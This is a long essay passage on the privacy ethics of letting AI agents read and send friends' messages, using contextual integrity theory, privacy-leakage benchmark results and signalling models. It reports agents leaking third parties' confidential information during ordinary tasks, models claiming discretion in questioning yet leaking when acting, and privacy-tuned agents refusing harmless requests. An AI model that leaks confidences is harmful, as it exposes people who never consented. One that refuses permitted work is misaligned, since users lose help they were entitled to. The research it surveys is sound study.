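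An agent may also bring a friend's news into a setting outside the friendship, such as work. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), which is about law, identifies this as an acute concern with personal assistants that have broad access to a user's data, particularly if they handle both private and professional life. Suppose Priya is also Maya's colleague. Months after the dinner, Maya asks the same agent to plan the spring workload, and it suggests finding cover for Priya. The suggestion is sensible and might go straight into a document that their manager reads. Hannah could make the same slip, but she would probably realise that she knew about the pregnancy only as a friend.

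Even within one setting, an agent can easily misjudge who will see what it writes. *Capable but Careless* (2026), a study of agents that operate computers, points out that everyone invited to a calendar event can see its description. If the agent writes "no soft cheese, Priya pregnant" in the description of Saturday's event, all the guests can read it. Some designers now build Nissenbaum's parameters into the software. In *PrivacyFlow* (2026), an agent has to label each planned flow of information with these parameters and judge it before acting.

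### What Maya can agree to

Maya can agree to let an agent read what she has written about herself, and in doing so she accepts the risk that the company will keep her complaints about her boss. But half of her conversation with Priya is Priya's, and Maya gives access to both halves when she taps "allow".

Websites and apps usually rely on notice and choice, an approach that treats a practice as acceptable once the company has told people about it and given them a chance to refuse. Nissenbaum objects that, under this approach, it doesn't matter what the practice is. Another defect here is that the company gives the notice and the choice to Maya, while much of the information is about her friends.

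For Nissenbaum, consent is one of many transmission principles, so Maya does not need permission for everything. Tom would be surprised if she asked before letting an agent read that he was running ten minutes late. But when consent is required, it has to come from the right person. Nissenbaum suggests that an app for friends might reasonably require the subject's consent as a general rule. Under that rule, Priya would have to agree before the agent could use her news, and Maya could not agree for her.

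The rule is hard to apply to a whole message history. Maya's may contain news about hundreds of people, including some she has lost touch with and some who have died. Tom cannot consent for his wife, although people going through a separation need to be able to talk to someone about it. If Maya asks whether software may read about Priya's pregnancy, Priya may say yes out of politeness, without knowing much about what the company stores. Consent therefore seems more useful for a few sensitive conversations than for a whole history. Maya could ask Priya and Tom, keep the agent out of her other conversations, and type the guest list herself.

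Maya should not assume that her friends would answer as she would. *It's My Agent, Not Me* (2025), a study of how people share private information through personal agents, cites earlier research in which people's decisions about disclosure varied with their role in the communication and from person to person. As the sender, Maya gets the convenience of the agent, so she may accept its access more easily than Priya does.

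Priya asked Maya not to tell anyone because she wanted to decide when the news spread. Giving it to an agent that writes to all of Maya's friends makes it more likely to spread early. Maya might protest that software isn't "anyone", and Priya was probably thinking only of people when she asked, but the risk to Priya is the same. Maya can ask Priya in one message whether she minds. If she would rather not ask, she can keep the agent out of the conversation and lose almost nothing.

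### A confidant that is not a person

An agent might still expose Priya less than Hannah would. Battisti discusses Jamie's use of ChatGPT to make peace with Kia, and considers an objector who compares it to asking friends for advice. The objector adds that Kia might have privacy reasons for not wanting Jamie to discuss the argument with friends, and that these reasons do not arise with ChatGPT. Battisti answers the comparison on other grounds and does not dispute the point about privacy.

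The remark is partly right. Unlike ChatGPT, a mutual friend will see Kia again socially. He may take sides or treat her with pity, and she cannot make him forget what he heard. Similarly, Priya may be looking forward to telling Hannah herself, and she loses that chance if Hannah reads the news on Maya's phone, but not if a chatbot does.

But a mutual friend also has reasons to be discreet. Jamie can ask him to keep the argument to himself, and he may care about Kia as much as about Jamie. The company that runs ChatGPT has no such tie to Kia. Jamie shares the argument either way, and Kia might reasonably prefer that it go to the friend or to ChatGPT. The chatbot in Battisti's example replies only to Jamie, whereas Maya's agent writes to Hannah and everyone else on the guest list.

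Someone who defends the agent may reply that when a machine reads a message, no person learns what it says. Spam filters have scanned people's email for decades, and hardly anyone feels that a stranger has been reading their letters. Software does not think less of Tom because his marriage failed. Nissenbaum could accept much of this, since she does not regard all data collection as a violation of privacy. If the software read Priya's message, used it to choose a menu and kept nothing, it would be hard to say what she had lost.

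The reply is much weaker if the agent keeps what it reads. Nissenbaum observes that one party recording and storing all of someone's shopping affects privacy differently from ten people each glimpsing some of it on different days. A stored note can also hurt someone even if nobody new sees it. Suppose the agent records Priya's due date, and she then has a miscarriage. Months later it reminds Maya to send congratulations, or sends them itself.

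Software can also infer information that nobody gave it. In a case Nissenbaum discusses, the American retailer Target analysed purchases to identify pregnant customers. Customers who accept that a shop knows what they bought might still be shocked that it knows they are pregnant. Nissenbaum argues that norms for information about vitamins and toiletries do not automatically apply to a pregnancy inferred from them. It may make sense to restrict the purchase information too, because of what it can reveal. Maya's agent might infer Priya's pregnancy from a refused glass of wine and a hospital appointment before Priya had told anyone. A company's computer would then hold the news, even though Maya had not betrayed a confidence.

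People may also be reading what the software reads. In 2019 a whistleblower revealed that contractors working for Apple were listening to recordings from its voice assistant, Siri, and often heard confidential or intimate moments. Oomen, Gonçalves and Mols (2024), in *Rage Against the Artificial Intelligence*, examined this case and six others using nearly 185,000 social media posts, along with news reports and press releases. They concluded that people mostly objected to how companies handled transparency and consent and to individuals' lack of influence, and less often to the AI itself. The Siri case fits this well, since users already knew that software was listening to them. The case is old, so it is weak evidence of what companies do with agents' data now. But a person who relies on the difference between software and people has to find out whether any people have access.

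Courts can also force people to reveal information, and *Privacy in Context* includes such compulsion among its transmission principles. Tom is getting divorced, and lawyers in a bitter divorce may want to see what he told his friends about money or the children. Depending on the country, they might already be able to get this from Maya's phone. The agent adds another copy, which may survive after she deletes the conversation, and the company holding it has less reason than she does to protect him.

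Letting an agent read a message seems best understood as creating a risk of exposure, which is usually less serious than telling a friend. The risk grows with how much the company stores and how many people can access it. It is also greater if the agent can write to others, since one careless sentence could tell Hannah what the message said. Priya may be willing to take this risk, but Maya should not take it for her just to save some typing.

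### Old norms and missing norms

Contextual integrity starts from existing norms, so it may seem to protect bad ones. In *Privacy in Context*, Nissenbaum admits that the theory in its simplest form is "inherently conservative", because it treats any departure from custom as a problem. Some families expect people to keep quiet about what happens in a marriage. A woman in such a family breaks that custom if she describes her husband's rages to a chatbot and asks whether they are normal. Nissenbaum answers that there is only a presumption in favour of custom, which people can overcome by showing that the new practice is morally better. That is easy to show here, since silence protects the husband and harms his wife.

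A harder case arises when technology makes an old injustice worse without breaking any norm. In *Socially Disruptive Technologies, Contextual Integrity, and Conservatism About Moral Change*, the philosopher Ibo van de Poel (2022) doubts that contextual integrity can detect every morally important effect of new technology. Suppose a husband has always read his wife's messages, everyone around them accepts this, and he now has an agent summarise them for him every evening. Someone who looked only for departures from custom might find little to object to. Nissenbaum concedes that some norms may have lasted because they suit the powerful, and she hopes that her evaluation would reveal this. She has also said that evaluators can map the flow of information and directly assess the interests, values and purposes involved, without needing an earlier practice for comparison. Such an evaluation would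 be enough to condemn the husband's summaries, but someone would have to think of carrying it out.

Other critics worry about settings that have no norms yet. In *Why you Should not use CI to Evaluate Socially Disruptive Technology*, Prégent (2025) objects to borrowing norms from other settings. Nissenbaum compared searching the web to using a library, where librarians keep readers' records confidential, and concluded that search companies should do the same. Prégent argues that library norms have authority because they developed in libraries, and lose it when applied to the web. Diamantis adds that his library asked for his driving licence before giving his son a card. By the same analogy, Google could ask for identification before every search.

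Maya could be tempted to borrow norms in the same way, and she can get whatever answer she wants by choosing the right comparison. If her agent is like a diary, she may put anything about Priya into it. If it is like a secretary, it may read Maya's letters as long as it is discreet. If it is like a mutual friend, she must not tell it about the pregnancy at all.

But she does not need to borrow anything. Prégent does not object to judging a new tool by the norms of the setting it enters, such as judging a doctor's virtual assistant by the norms of health care. According to Diamantis, Nissenbaum similarly denied that social networks were a new setting with their own rules. Maya's agent has entered a friendship, where Priya's request for silence still applies. Friends lack something narrower, a shared view on whether letting software read a confidence counts as passing it on.

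Friends may not develop a privacy norm for agents soon. *Say Something Else* (2026) notes that people often disagree about what violates privacy and concludes that fixed filtering rules are not enough for agents. According to *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026), agents may work in many settings at once and help shape the settings in which people expect privacy norms to apply. Researchers still disagree about whether to revise, add to or replace contextual integrity, the theory that privacy depends on the norms of each setting.

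According to Prégent, Nissenbaum accepts that it is sometimes impossible to find a relevant norm, and replies that other theories of privacy do no better in such cases. This does not help Maya decide what to do, but Nissenbaum's suggestion of going directly to interests and purposes helps more. Priya gains very little from having the agent read about her pregnancy and could lose a good deal. Friends also need to be able to confide in each other. If Priya suspects that whatever she types to Maya ends up in a company's records, she may stop telling Maya things, much as frightened patients stop telling their doctors. This is a good reason to keep the agent out of the conversation unless Priya agrees, even if their friends have no custom about it.

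Perhaps the most troubling objection is that norms can change too gradually for anyone to resist. Diamantis argues that companies could make practices people would now reject into the new standard by taking small steps, each close to what people already accept. He quotes Nissenbaum's admission that her theory "appears to provide no buffer against insidious shifts". He is mainly concerned with courts, where companies can afford the lawyers to exploit a vague standard, and he does not claim that any other theory would do better. Vagueness is less dangerous between friends, who are not usually trying to defeat each other.

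Gradual change can affect friends just as much, however. Maya might let the agent search one conversation for Tom's new address, then let it search all of them, and then leave the permission on because it is convenient. A year later it has notes on everyone she knows. She might have refused this if someone had proposed it at the start, and her friends had no chance to object because they never heard about any of it. Before Priya confides anything else, Maya can at least tell her that an agent reads their messages.

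## How well AI agents keep information where it belongs

Whether Maya may let an agent read Priya's messages depends partly on how likely the agent is to repeat them. Researchers have measured this kind of discretion since at least 2023 using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tests for comparing AI systems.

### Turning a norm into a test

To build a test, researchers start with a norm, such as that a friend should not share news of a pregnancy she heard in confidence, and invent a scenario in which an agent could break it. For Maya's dinner, they might fill an imaginary inbox with messages about diets, trains and Priya's news, and tell the agent to invite everyone. They would list the facts the invitations must include, such as the date and address, and those they must leave out. They need both lists because an agent that sent no invitations would pass a test that checked only for leaks.

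*PrivacyLens* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2024) includes 493 tests along these lines. In one of them, John is talking to a few companies about switching jobs, and his agent has to email his manager. The researchers began with a one-line description of the flow that would break the norm, covering all five of Nissenbaum's parameters. GPT-4 expanded the line into a short story, avoiding words like "confidential" that would give the answer away. It then simulated the contents of John's apps, so that an agent checking his calendar would find a lunch with a recruiter from a firm called TechAdvance. The instructions did not tell the agent what to leave out. The model under test wrote the email, and another model judged whether a reader could infer from it that John was talking to other companies, and how well the email did what John had asked.

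The email could fail this test without mentioning a job search, since a manager who reads about the lunch could infer it. Shao and colleagues also point out that the same information would be fine to include if it came from a meeting the manager had attended. A filter that looked only for forbidden words would not detect the implied job search or account for where the information came from.

### Saying the right thing and doing it

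ConfAIde, a benchmark from 2023, consisted mainly of questions about what it would be appropriate to reveal. GPT-4 revealed private information inappropriately 39% of the time, according to *CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025). Shao and colleagues questioned models and also had them act. GPT-4 correctly said that sending the private information was unacceptable in about 98% of cases, but leaked it in 26% when it had to write the message. Claude 3 Sonnet answered almost every question correctly but leaked information in 38% of cases. Telling the models to protect privacy barely helped, and larger models gave better answers but did not leak less.

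Those models are now outdated, and a later study suggests that not every model had this gap. In *AgentDAM*, Zharmagambetov, Pavlova and colleagues (2025) gave agents 246 tasks on working copies of a shopping site, a discussion forum and a code-sharing site. One agent had to comment on a colleague's code after reading a chat that also mentioned Rachel's upcoming absence, and it included the absence in its comment. The paper concludes that questioning models makes them look more discreet than they are, but the table behind this conclusion appears to list the agents' task-completion rates in place of their privacy scores. When the privacy scores from the main results are used instead, GPT-4o still did much better when questioned (91.5%) than when acting (63.8%), but GPT-4 Turbo did about equally well at both, and two Llama models did better when acting. Maya can therefore learn little about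 her agent's discretion by asking it whether it would keep information private.

### What newer agents leak

Mireshghallah and colleagues studied assistants that remember a great deal about their users. They gave models roughly 147 facts about an invented person and had them write messages for around 46 purposes, such as negotiating a lease or telling a close friend about recent changes in their life. In one message, a model gave a company's benefits office the case number of a divorce. After one task, GPT-5 had revealed 0.1% of the person's facts somewhere they did not belong. This rose to 9.6% after 40 tasks, and to 25.1% when the model wrote every message five times. GPT-5 also included only 57% of the facts the messages needed. GPT-4o leaked less, 14.8%, but included only 44% of the needed facts.

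Keeping a secret is harder when revealing it would help. *MAGPIE* (Juneja, Pasupulati and colleagues, 2025) tested agents in 200 negotiations where private facts, such as an urgent deadline, affected what each side could accept. GPT-5 leaked 35.1% of the private information when it had to work out for itself what was private, and 25.0% when the instructions named the items to withhold. Most of these leaks were hints, not full disclosures. Naming the items reduced Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate only from 56.0% to 50.7%. It would therefore be worth telling an agent explicitly to keep Priya's secret, but Maya shouldn't rely on that instruction.

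*Capable but Careless* (2026) tested 15 agents that work across several apps. It used 117 everyday scenarios, such as sending a colleague a list of office supplies from a shopping list that also contains personal items. On average, the agents leaked something in 67.9% of scenarios. Claude Opus 4.7 leaked in 13.7% and included everything required in 81.2%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro leaked in 98.3% and included everything required in 96.6%. In *CI-Work* (2026), a benchmark of office tasks, violation rates ranged from 15.8% to 50.9%, and conveying more of the necessary information correlated moderately with leaking more.

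The most recent results come from Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentCIScope*, who gave 12 agents 936 tasks in apps including Gmail, WhatsApp and a calendar. An agent here is a model together with the software that connects it to the apps. Half of the 12 are shown below:

| Model and connecting software | Tasks completed | Leaked on first attempt | Leaked at least once in five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
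| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 97.1% | 32.5% | 46.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenClaw | 95.4% | 36.9% | 48.1% |
| Claude Opus 5, OpenClaw | 96.7% | 43.6% | 58.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI Agents SDK | 96.9% | 45.0% | 54.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google ADK | 95.4% | 79.3% | 96.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, Google ADK | 99.0% | 94.4% | 98.2% |

These tests are better for comparing agents than for predicting how often one will leak in ordinary use. Guo and colleagues wrote instructions that tempt an agent to say too much, for instance by asking for a complete account in the original wording, and kept only tasks on which another agent had already leaked. The scenarios in *Capable but Careless* come from a similar search for failures. The figures therefore do not mean that Claude Opus 5 would leak something in a third of dinner invitations. They do show that an agent can do its task very well and still be very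 indiscreet, and that the same model can leak more with different connecting software.

On average, the 12 agents leaked 17.1% of the credit-card details they were supposed to protect, but 76.5% of booking details and 84.7% of personal preferences. They seem to recognise a secret more easily when it belongs to a familiar sensitive category. An agent might therefore take more care with Priya's pregnancy, which looks like medical information, than with Tom's remark that he would rather not sit next to Leo.

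### Giving the agent less, or teaching it more

One remedy is data minimisation, which means giving or using only the information a task requires. Mireshghallah and colleagues tested the reverse by adding unneeded facts to GPT-5's memory while keeping the needed ones the same. As they added more, leaks rose steadily, but the model's messages included no more of the needed information. Leaving out unneeded facts should therefore not make the messages less useful, provided that someone can tell which facts are unneeded.

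Preventing leaks through software has proved difficult. Zharmagambetov and colleagues had a model filter the data before the agent saw it, with poor results. They did better by telling the agent to use only what was necessary, listing what counts as sensitive and showing it worked examples. GPT-4o then leaked in 8.5% of tasks instead of 36.2%, but the share it completed fell from 45.5% to 41.5%, mostly because agents refused harmless requests. In the memory tests, cautious instructions also led GPT-5 to leave out needed facts along with private ones. However, three simple safeguards in *Capable but Careless* made agents more useful while cutting leaks by 33 to 36 percentage points, not counting refusals.

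For a dinner, Maya can filter the information herself and give the agent only the practical details. But then the agent cannot ask Tom about his new flat, so his invitation will be less personal, and none of these usefulness scores measures that loss.

Another remedy is to train models to reason about the norms of a setting. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) describes a method in which a model works out what information suits the situation before carrying out the request. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for better responses, strengthens this habit using invented scenarios. Mireshghallah and colleagues compared a version of the Qwen-3 model that reasons before answering with one that does not. The reasoning version leaked less and included almost as many of the needed facts. This is only indirect evidence of how such training would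 affect a model's usefulness, because they tested reasoning in general, not training in privacy norms.

Training can also make an agent less discreet. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) reports that further training for helpfulness can lead a model to volunteer private details from its memory, such as by mentioning an inheritance dispute in a visa application. An update that makes Maya's agent more helpful could therefore make it worse at keeping Priya's secret.

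### Who decides what counts as a leak

Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025), in *Position*, examine nine works that apply contextual integrity to language models, including ConfAIde and PrivacyLens, and argue that all of them apply it too loosely. Some equate privacy with sharing as little as possible, and others with obeying the law, though photographing a stranger on a train may be legal and still violate their privacy. They also object to treating survey answers as norms, since what people prefer may differ from what serves the purposes of a setting. None of the nine works took Nissenbaum's final step of weighing the interests, values and purposes at stake. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu still consider the work useful, but want researchers to say so when they are testing data minimisation or legal compliance rather than contextual integrity.

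Zharmagambetov and colleagues say they test data minimisation, and *PrivacyFlow* points out that they count any use of the sensitive data as a leak, whoever receives it. By that standard, Maya could be leaking data if she asks her friend Tom how he is coping with his divorce, even though he told her about it himself and might be glad she asked. *PiSAs* (2026) makes a related criticism of the negotiation tests by Juneja and colleagues. Those tests penalise the disclosure of each secret, but nobody has judged who may properly receive it.

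Researchers also have to decide which disclosures count as wrong. Shao and colleagues drew on American laws, research on vulnerable groups and suggestions from paid participants, and kept a case if at least two of three people judged it sensitive. Mireshghallah and colleagues, and later Guo and colleagues, had a language model play three characters based on surveys of privacy attitudes: one very protective, one pragmatic and one unconcerned. They counted a disclosure as wrong only if all three agreed. This is weaker evidence than agreement among three people, because one model played every character.

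Guo and colleagues had a human check 157 of the protected facts, and the checker agreed with 94.3% of the labels. One disagreement was about whether hotel staff might learn a guest's preferences to serve them better. But Guo and colleagues also required each disclosure to break a written privacy rule, mostly from laws that govern organisations, so such a test would exclude much of what friends tell each other in confidence.

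Requiring unanimity also removes the hard cases. In the memory tests, about 56 of each person's 147 facts had no label for a typical task. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) argues that missing labels make the results difficult to reproduce. Because of them, Maya can also learn little from a good score about situations in which reasonable people disagree.

### Eight guests and thirty-two messages

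Suppose Maya's agent sends each guest an invitation and three replies, making 32 messages, and each message has a 1% chance of revealing something it should not. Suppose also that the messages are independent, meaning that a leak in one makes a leak in another neither more nor less likely. The chance of at least one leak is then

1 − (1 − 0.01)³² ≈ 0.275

or more than one in four. If the rate per message were 0.1%, the chance would be about 3%, and if it were 5%, about 81%. The 1% is only an illustration, since tests made of difficult cases cannot supply an everyday rate.

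An agent's leaks are probably not independent of one another. Claude Opus 5 leaked on 32.5% of Guo and colleagues' tasks at the first attempt. If each attempt at every task had carried that same independent risk, 86% of the tasks would have produced a leak within five attempts, but only 46.0% did. The agent seems to have leaked repeatedly on some tasks and rarely on others. Leaks in Maya's 32 messages may cluster too, because the messages come from the same agent using the same memory, although they are not repeated attempts at one task.

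If each of a dinner's 32 messages has a 1% risk of a leak, the chance of at least one leak is 1% if the messages all leak together and 32% if no more than one can leak. The average number of leaks per dinner is 0.32 in both cases. Clustering therefore makes a dinner less likely to have any leak, but increases the number of leaks when one occurs. For example, an agent that puts Priya's news into a text it adapts for every guest will tell all of them.

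### What Maya should check

Maya should first check what the agent can open and what it has stored. It may well repeat a message she has told it to keep quiet about, which it cannot do if it has never seen the message. If it needs access to a conversation, she should grant it for this task and withdraw it afterwards. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) recommends such temporary permissions for high-stakes work. Although a dinner is not high-stakes, a friend's secret deserves similar care.

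They also class drafting an email as reversible and sending one as irreversible, and recommend stricter controls on sending. For Maya, this means letting the agent draft freely but approving what it sends, at least when a message goes beyond practical details. She should check drafts for information about anyone other than the recipient, and ask whether that person would want the recipient to know it. She should check calendar entries and group chats just as carefully.

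A few good drafts don't give Maya enough reason to stop checking, since an agent may leak information on a later attempt at the same task. She should check again after an update or a change of app, even if the new app uses the same model.

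## What happens when delegating becomes common

So far only Maya has had an agent. If her friends get agents, she will receive delegated messages too, and she may like that less than sending them. Some practices also work well only while few people adopt them. Standing up at a concert, for example, gives you a better view until everyone else stands.

### Willing to send, less willing to receive

In *Delegation Asymmetry in Agentic Recommender Systems*, Leshchikova, Zaytsev and colleagues (2026) analysed a survey that the dating platform Fledge.Love gave to 2,617 of its users. The platform showed them mock-ups of an agent that would message their matches for them. It asked how they would feel if the agent talked with a potential partner while they were away, and how they would feel if someone else's agent responded to them. In each case, they could welcome the idea, say they might go along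 with it, or reject it.

Of those who answered, 40.7% were more willing to send an agent than to talk to one, and only 2.1% were the other way round. Most of the rest rejected both. Leshchikova and colleagues call about a quarter of users asymmetric delegators. Almost all of this group wanted to try sending an agent or thought they might, but only 10% would definitely talk to an agent that contacted them.

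To measure the gap, Leshchikova and colleagues put the answers on a common scale of receptivity to agents, on which the average user scores 0 and one unit is one standard deviation. The threshold for an answer is the score at which a user has an even chance of being at least that welcoming. For "I might try it", about sending an agent, the threshold was −0.38. For "might engage", about talking to someone else's, it was 0.32, and for a definite yes it was 1.39. The chance that a user with score θ is at least as welcoming as an answer with threshold *b* is

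1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

where *a* measures how sharply the question separates receptive users from unreceptive ones. It was 4.20 for the question about sending and 2.82 for the one about receiving. An average user therefore had an 83% chance of at least considering sending an agent, but only a 29% chance of at least considering talking to one.

Leshchikova and colleagues then estimated what would happen if users met at random. When they counted only definite answers, the average chance that a user would send an agent was 38%, and the average chance that a recipient would talk to it was 11.6%. Multiplying these gives 4.4%, the share of pairs in which a willing sender meets a willing recipient. (Anna writing to Boris and Boris writing to Anna count as separate pairs.) Counting each "might" as half a yes raises the share to 12.8%.

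These figures come from one platform, and more than nine in ten respondents answered in Russian. They were reacting to mock-ups, so they may behave differently when a real agent writes to them. Two of the four authors work for a company, Fleamily. The two questions also differed in more than who was sending. An agent that fills in "while you are away" may sound more reasonable than one that simply responds. Users of a dating site are mostly strangers to each other, whereas Tom knows Maya, which gives him more reason to answer her agent but also more reason to want to hear from Maya herself.

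### What people expect of everyone else

People also expect others to use AI more than they would themselves. Purcell, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Fears about AI-mediated communication are grounded in different expectations*, asked 765 Americans about AI that alters someone's text, voice or video in a conversation. Some participants rated how likely they were to use it themselves, and their answers averaged 40 on a scale from 0 to 100. Others rated how likely other people were to use it, and their answers averaged 71. The sample was nationally representative, so the two averages should have been much closer if everyone had answered accurately. Purcell and colleagues conclude that people overestimate others' use, though some may also have understated their own.

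Respondents also rated how acceptable such use was. Each extra 10 points of acceptability went with about 8 more points of expected use when people were judging themselves, but only 3 when they were judging others. Purcell and colleagues take this to mean that people expect others to use AI irresponsibly. That seems a little strong, because other people act on their own views about what is acceptable. A respondent's view should therefore predict her own behaviour better than it predicts theirs, even if everyone is responsible.

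Respondents rated other people's use as slightly more acceptable than their own. This seems to conflict with the dating survey, but Purcell and colleagues didn't ask anyone to imagine receiving the messages. They also collected their data in 2021 and 2022, and Setionago notes that their respondents may have been thinking of friends, relatives or strangers.

The belief that everyone else delegates can be partly self-fulfilling. If Maya thinks her friends' messages come from agents, she may see little point in writing her own. Yet Dolan reports that in Zhu and Molnar's experiments, even heavy users of AI seldom suspected that a particular message was written by AI. People can apparently believe that AI use is widespread without suspecting the message they are reading.

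### Would Maya accept the same treatment?

Asymmetric delegators seem to break the Golden Rule, since they want to send agents to others but would not accept one themselves. Leshchikova and colleagues simulated a similar rule for the dating platform, under which users could send an agent only if they had roughly an even chance of talking to someone else's. The simulated rule excluded 65% of the likely senders and more than halved the share of pairs with a willing sender and a willing recipient.

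However, the rule screened only senders, so recipients were no happier to hear from the agents that remained. The chance that a recipient would definitely talk to an agent stayed at 11.6%. This illustrates the old objection to the Golden Rule that other people may not share one's tastes. Someone who would love to chat with Tom's agent can follow the rule and still annoy Tom by sending him her own. When the simulation instead directed agents to the quarter of users most receptive to them, the chance rose to 39.4%. Maya would do better to consider what Tom wants than what she would want in his place, and she can ask him.

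It is not unfair in itself to prefer sending agent-written messages to receiving them, just as most people would rather give advice than receive it. Sending one becomes unfair when the sender saves effort by making work for the recipient, for example if the recipient has to read four paragraphs to find out what time dinner is.

Immanuel Kant proposed a different test, which is whether a person could will that everyone act on the same principle. In his best-known example, a man borrows money by promising to repay it, although he knows he can't. If everyone in need did this, nobody would believe such promises and he couldn't get the loan, so his plan works only if other people don't do the same.

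Maya passes Kant's test if her agent only gives out the address, because guests would still find the right house if every host did the same. But if she has the agent write tender messages so that her friends will think she spent time on them, she fails, because her friends would stop believing that if everyone did it.

The result depends on how she describes what she is doing. An honest description has to include whatever her plan relies on, which here is her friends' belief that she wrote the messages herself. "I use software to help me write" sounds harmless, and everyone could do it, but it leaves this out. If she tells her friends about the agent, she no longer relies on that belief.

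### When kind words become cheap

In signalling theory, which the economist Michael Spence developed in the 1970s, an action is good evidence about a person if people of a different kind would find it too hard or expensive to imitate. Zhu and Molnar apply the theory to personal messages and argue that AI may make them less credible by making them easy to fake.

Suppose that a sender gains 3 if Tom believes she cares about him. Writing him a thoughtful message costs a caring sender 1, because she already has things she wants to say. It costs an indifferent sender 4, because she has to rack her brains. Half the people who might write to him care about him. Then agents arrive and cut the cost to 0.1 for everyone:

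| Situation | Caring sender's gain | Indifferent sender's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Senders write for themselves | 3 − 1 = 2 | 3 − 4 = −1 |
| Agents write, and Tom still believes every message | 3 − 0.1 = 2.9 | 3 − 0.1 = 2.9 |
| Agents write, and Tom knows that half the senders don't care | 1.5 − 0.1 = 1.4 | 1.5 − 0.1 = 1.4 |

Before agents, an indifferent sender would lose more than she gained by writing, so only people who cared wrote, and Tom could believe them. With agents, everyone gains by sending a message. Tom now gets thoughtful messages from people who care and people who don't, and he can't tell which are which. Once he realises this, he gives each sender the same 50% chance of caring as he did before reading her message, which halves what the message is worth to her. Everyone still sends one, because silence would now look like indifference.

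The caring sender's payoff falls from 2 to 1.4, even though her messages take a tenth of the effort they used to. It would rise above 2 only if more than 70% of the people writing to Tom cared about him. If she gives up the agent and Tom can't tell, her payoff falls to 0.5, because she puts in the full effort of writing and he still only half believes she cares.

Tom could learn something from the original message because being believed was worth more than the effort of writing for a caring sender, but less than the effort for an indifferent one. Effort alone would not have made the message informative. If writing had taken everyone 1 unit of effort, everyone would have written, and if it had taken everyone 5, nobody would have.

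Zhu and Molnar's trusting readers seem to be in the situation in the middle row. It suits senders very well, but it means Tom trusts some people he shouldn't.

*Generative AI as Economic Agents* (2024) gives a related example in which a professor writes letters to an employer about students. When AI reduces the effort of writing a strong letter from 4 units to 1, the chance that the employer takes such a letter into account falls from two in three to one in six. Fewer students get jobs, and the professor is worse off. The professor would do better to give up the AI but has no way to commit to doing so.

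According to *Making Talk Cheap* (2025), job applicants on a labour platform used to send employers a stronger signal when they put more effort into a written proposal. Among proposals written with the platform's AI tool, more effort went with a weaker signal, although the average signal was stronger. Even before language models, applicants completed more than three-quarters of applications in under two minutes, including the time they spent reading the advertisement. A reader can apparently learn something from even a minute's writing, and software can remove that information while saving the writer hardly any time.

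The loss need not be total. *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (2026) describes outcomes in which only some of the weaker senders imitate the stronger ones, so a good message still improves the reader's opinion a little. Tom also has years of other evidence about Maya, which an employer lacks about an applicant. But the numerical example leaves out one possible loss, because it treats how much each friend cares as fixed. In the gratitude experiment, people felt more grateful after writing for 15 minutes. If writing to Tom makes his friends care about him more, using an agent could make them care less, as well as making it harder for him to tell how much they care.

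### Why a dinner invitation holds up better

Hosting a guest has always taken more effort than writing the invitation. Suppose that having Tom to dinner brings any host a benefit of 3, and that the money, cooking and free evening it takes are a burden of 1 to a caring host, who enjoys his company, and 4 to an indifferent one. If an agent writes the invitation, adding a burden of 0.1, the caring host still gains 1.9 by inviting him and the indifferent host would lose 1.1. Only the caring host invites him, so Tom can conclude that she wants him there, whether or not she wrote the invitation herself.

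Someone who sends a dinner invitation still has to host the dinner, but nearly all the effort in a condolence note is in the writing. Once an agent does that writing, the bereaved person has little left by which to judge how much the sender cares.

Some invitations also take little effort. Adding Tom to a table of eight is much less work than cooking for him alone, so an indifferent host might include him to make up the numbers. Inviting someone who is certain to refuse takes almost no effort. The agent can also order the food, although it can't spend the evening with Tom.

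A friend who wants people to believe her sympathy can still do something that takes time and effort, such as bringing a meal or sitting with the bereaved person for an afternoon. If agents become common, people may rely more on visits and less on words to show sympathy. That would be hard on friends who live abroad or are too ill to travel, because words are most of what they can offer.

### An agent in the group chat

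Friends also talk in groups, where one person's agent affects everybody. *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (Borges and Gill, 2026) describes Liv, an agent that engineer Leonardo Borges built and added to nine group chats. Fifteen to twenty people encountered it over two months, and twelve of them answered written questions about it. Liv had its own name, picture and phone number, so it didn't pose as Borges.

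The groups developed very different norms, mostly without formal discussion. Borges asked each member of one group separately whether they were comfortable with Liv, but added it to others without asking. One group existed only to try to break it, and a Portuguese-speaking group became shy. Several people tested its discretion by asking for gossip about Borges, and one said its refusal had improved their attitude. Another didn't want to hear how the software worked and told Borges, "you're ruining the magic". When someone summoned Meta's standard assistant into a chat, a member told that assistant to leave, while Liv stayed.

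Everyone could see when Liv was speaking, but they couldn't tell who had decided what it would say. Liv might be carrying out a request Borges had just made, following an earlier instruction, or acting on its own initiative, and the messages looked the same in each case. When Liv organised lunches using Borges's credit card and email account, his friends couldn't tell whether he had chosen the restaurant.

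Disclosure alone does not solve this problem. If Maya's agent introduces itself and invites Leo at the last minute, he knows that software wrote to him, but not whether Maya changed her mind about him or the agent noticed an empty chair. Borges and Gill recommend giving the people affected a readable record of how each action came about. For an invitation, one sentence would often be enough. Leo learns more from "Maya asked me to invite you", if it is true, than from "I'm Maya's assistant".

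Agreeing to have Liv in a chat was also different from agreeing to let it store what people said there. One woman was hurt that Liv had not reacted to a photo of her baby. She had accepted Liv's presence, but nobody had told her that the photo could end up in a memory that Borges controlled. Borges and Gill think groups should be able to limit what an agent does, whatever its owner prefers. That seems fair, though a member who objects may have to choose between putting up with the agent and annoying a friend.

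Borges had Liv phone friends to wish them a happy birthday. He and Gill find it "genuinely ambiguous" whether delegating such tasks enriches these contacts or makes them less meaningful. Three of the twelve respondents later built their own agents, which suggests the practice could spread quickly among friends. But Borges built Liv, analysed the conversations himself and sells a product based on it, as he and Gill disclose. The respondents were his friends, and they didn't include anyone who left a group or refused to join one. The account is therefore good evidence that these problems can arise, but not of how often they do.

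### What senders stop practising

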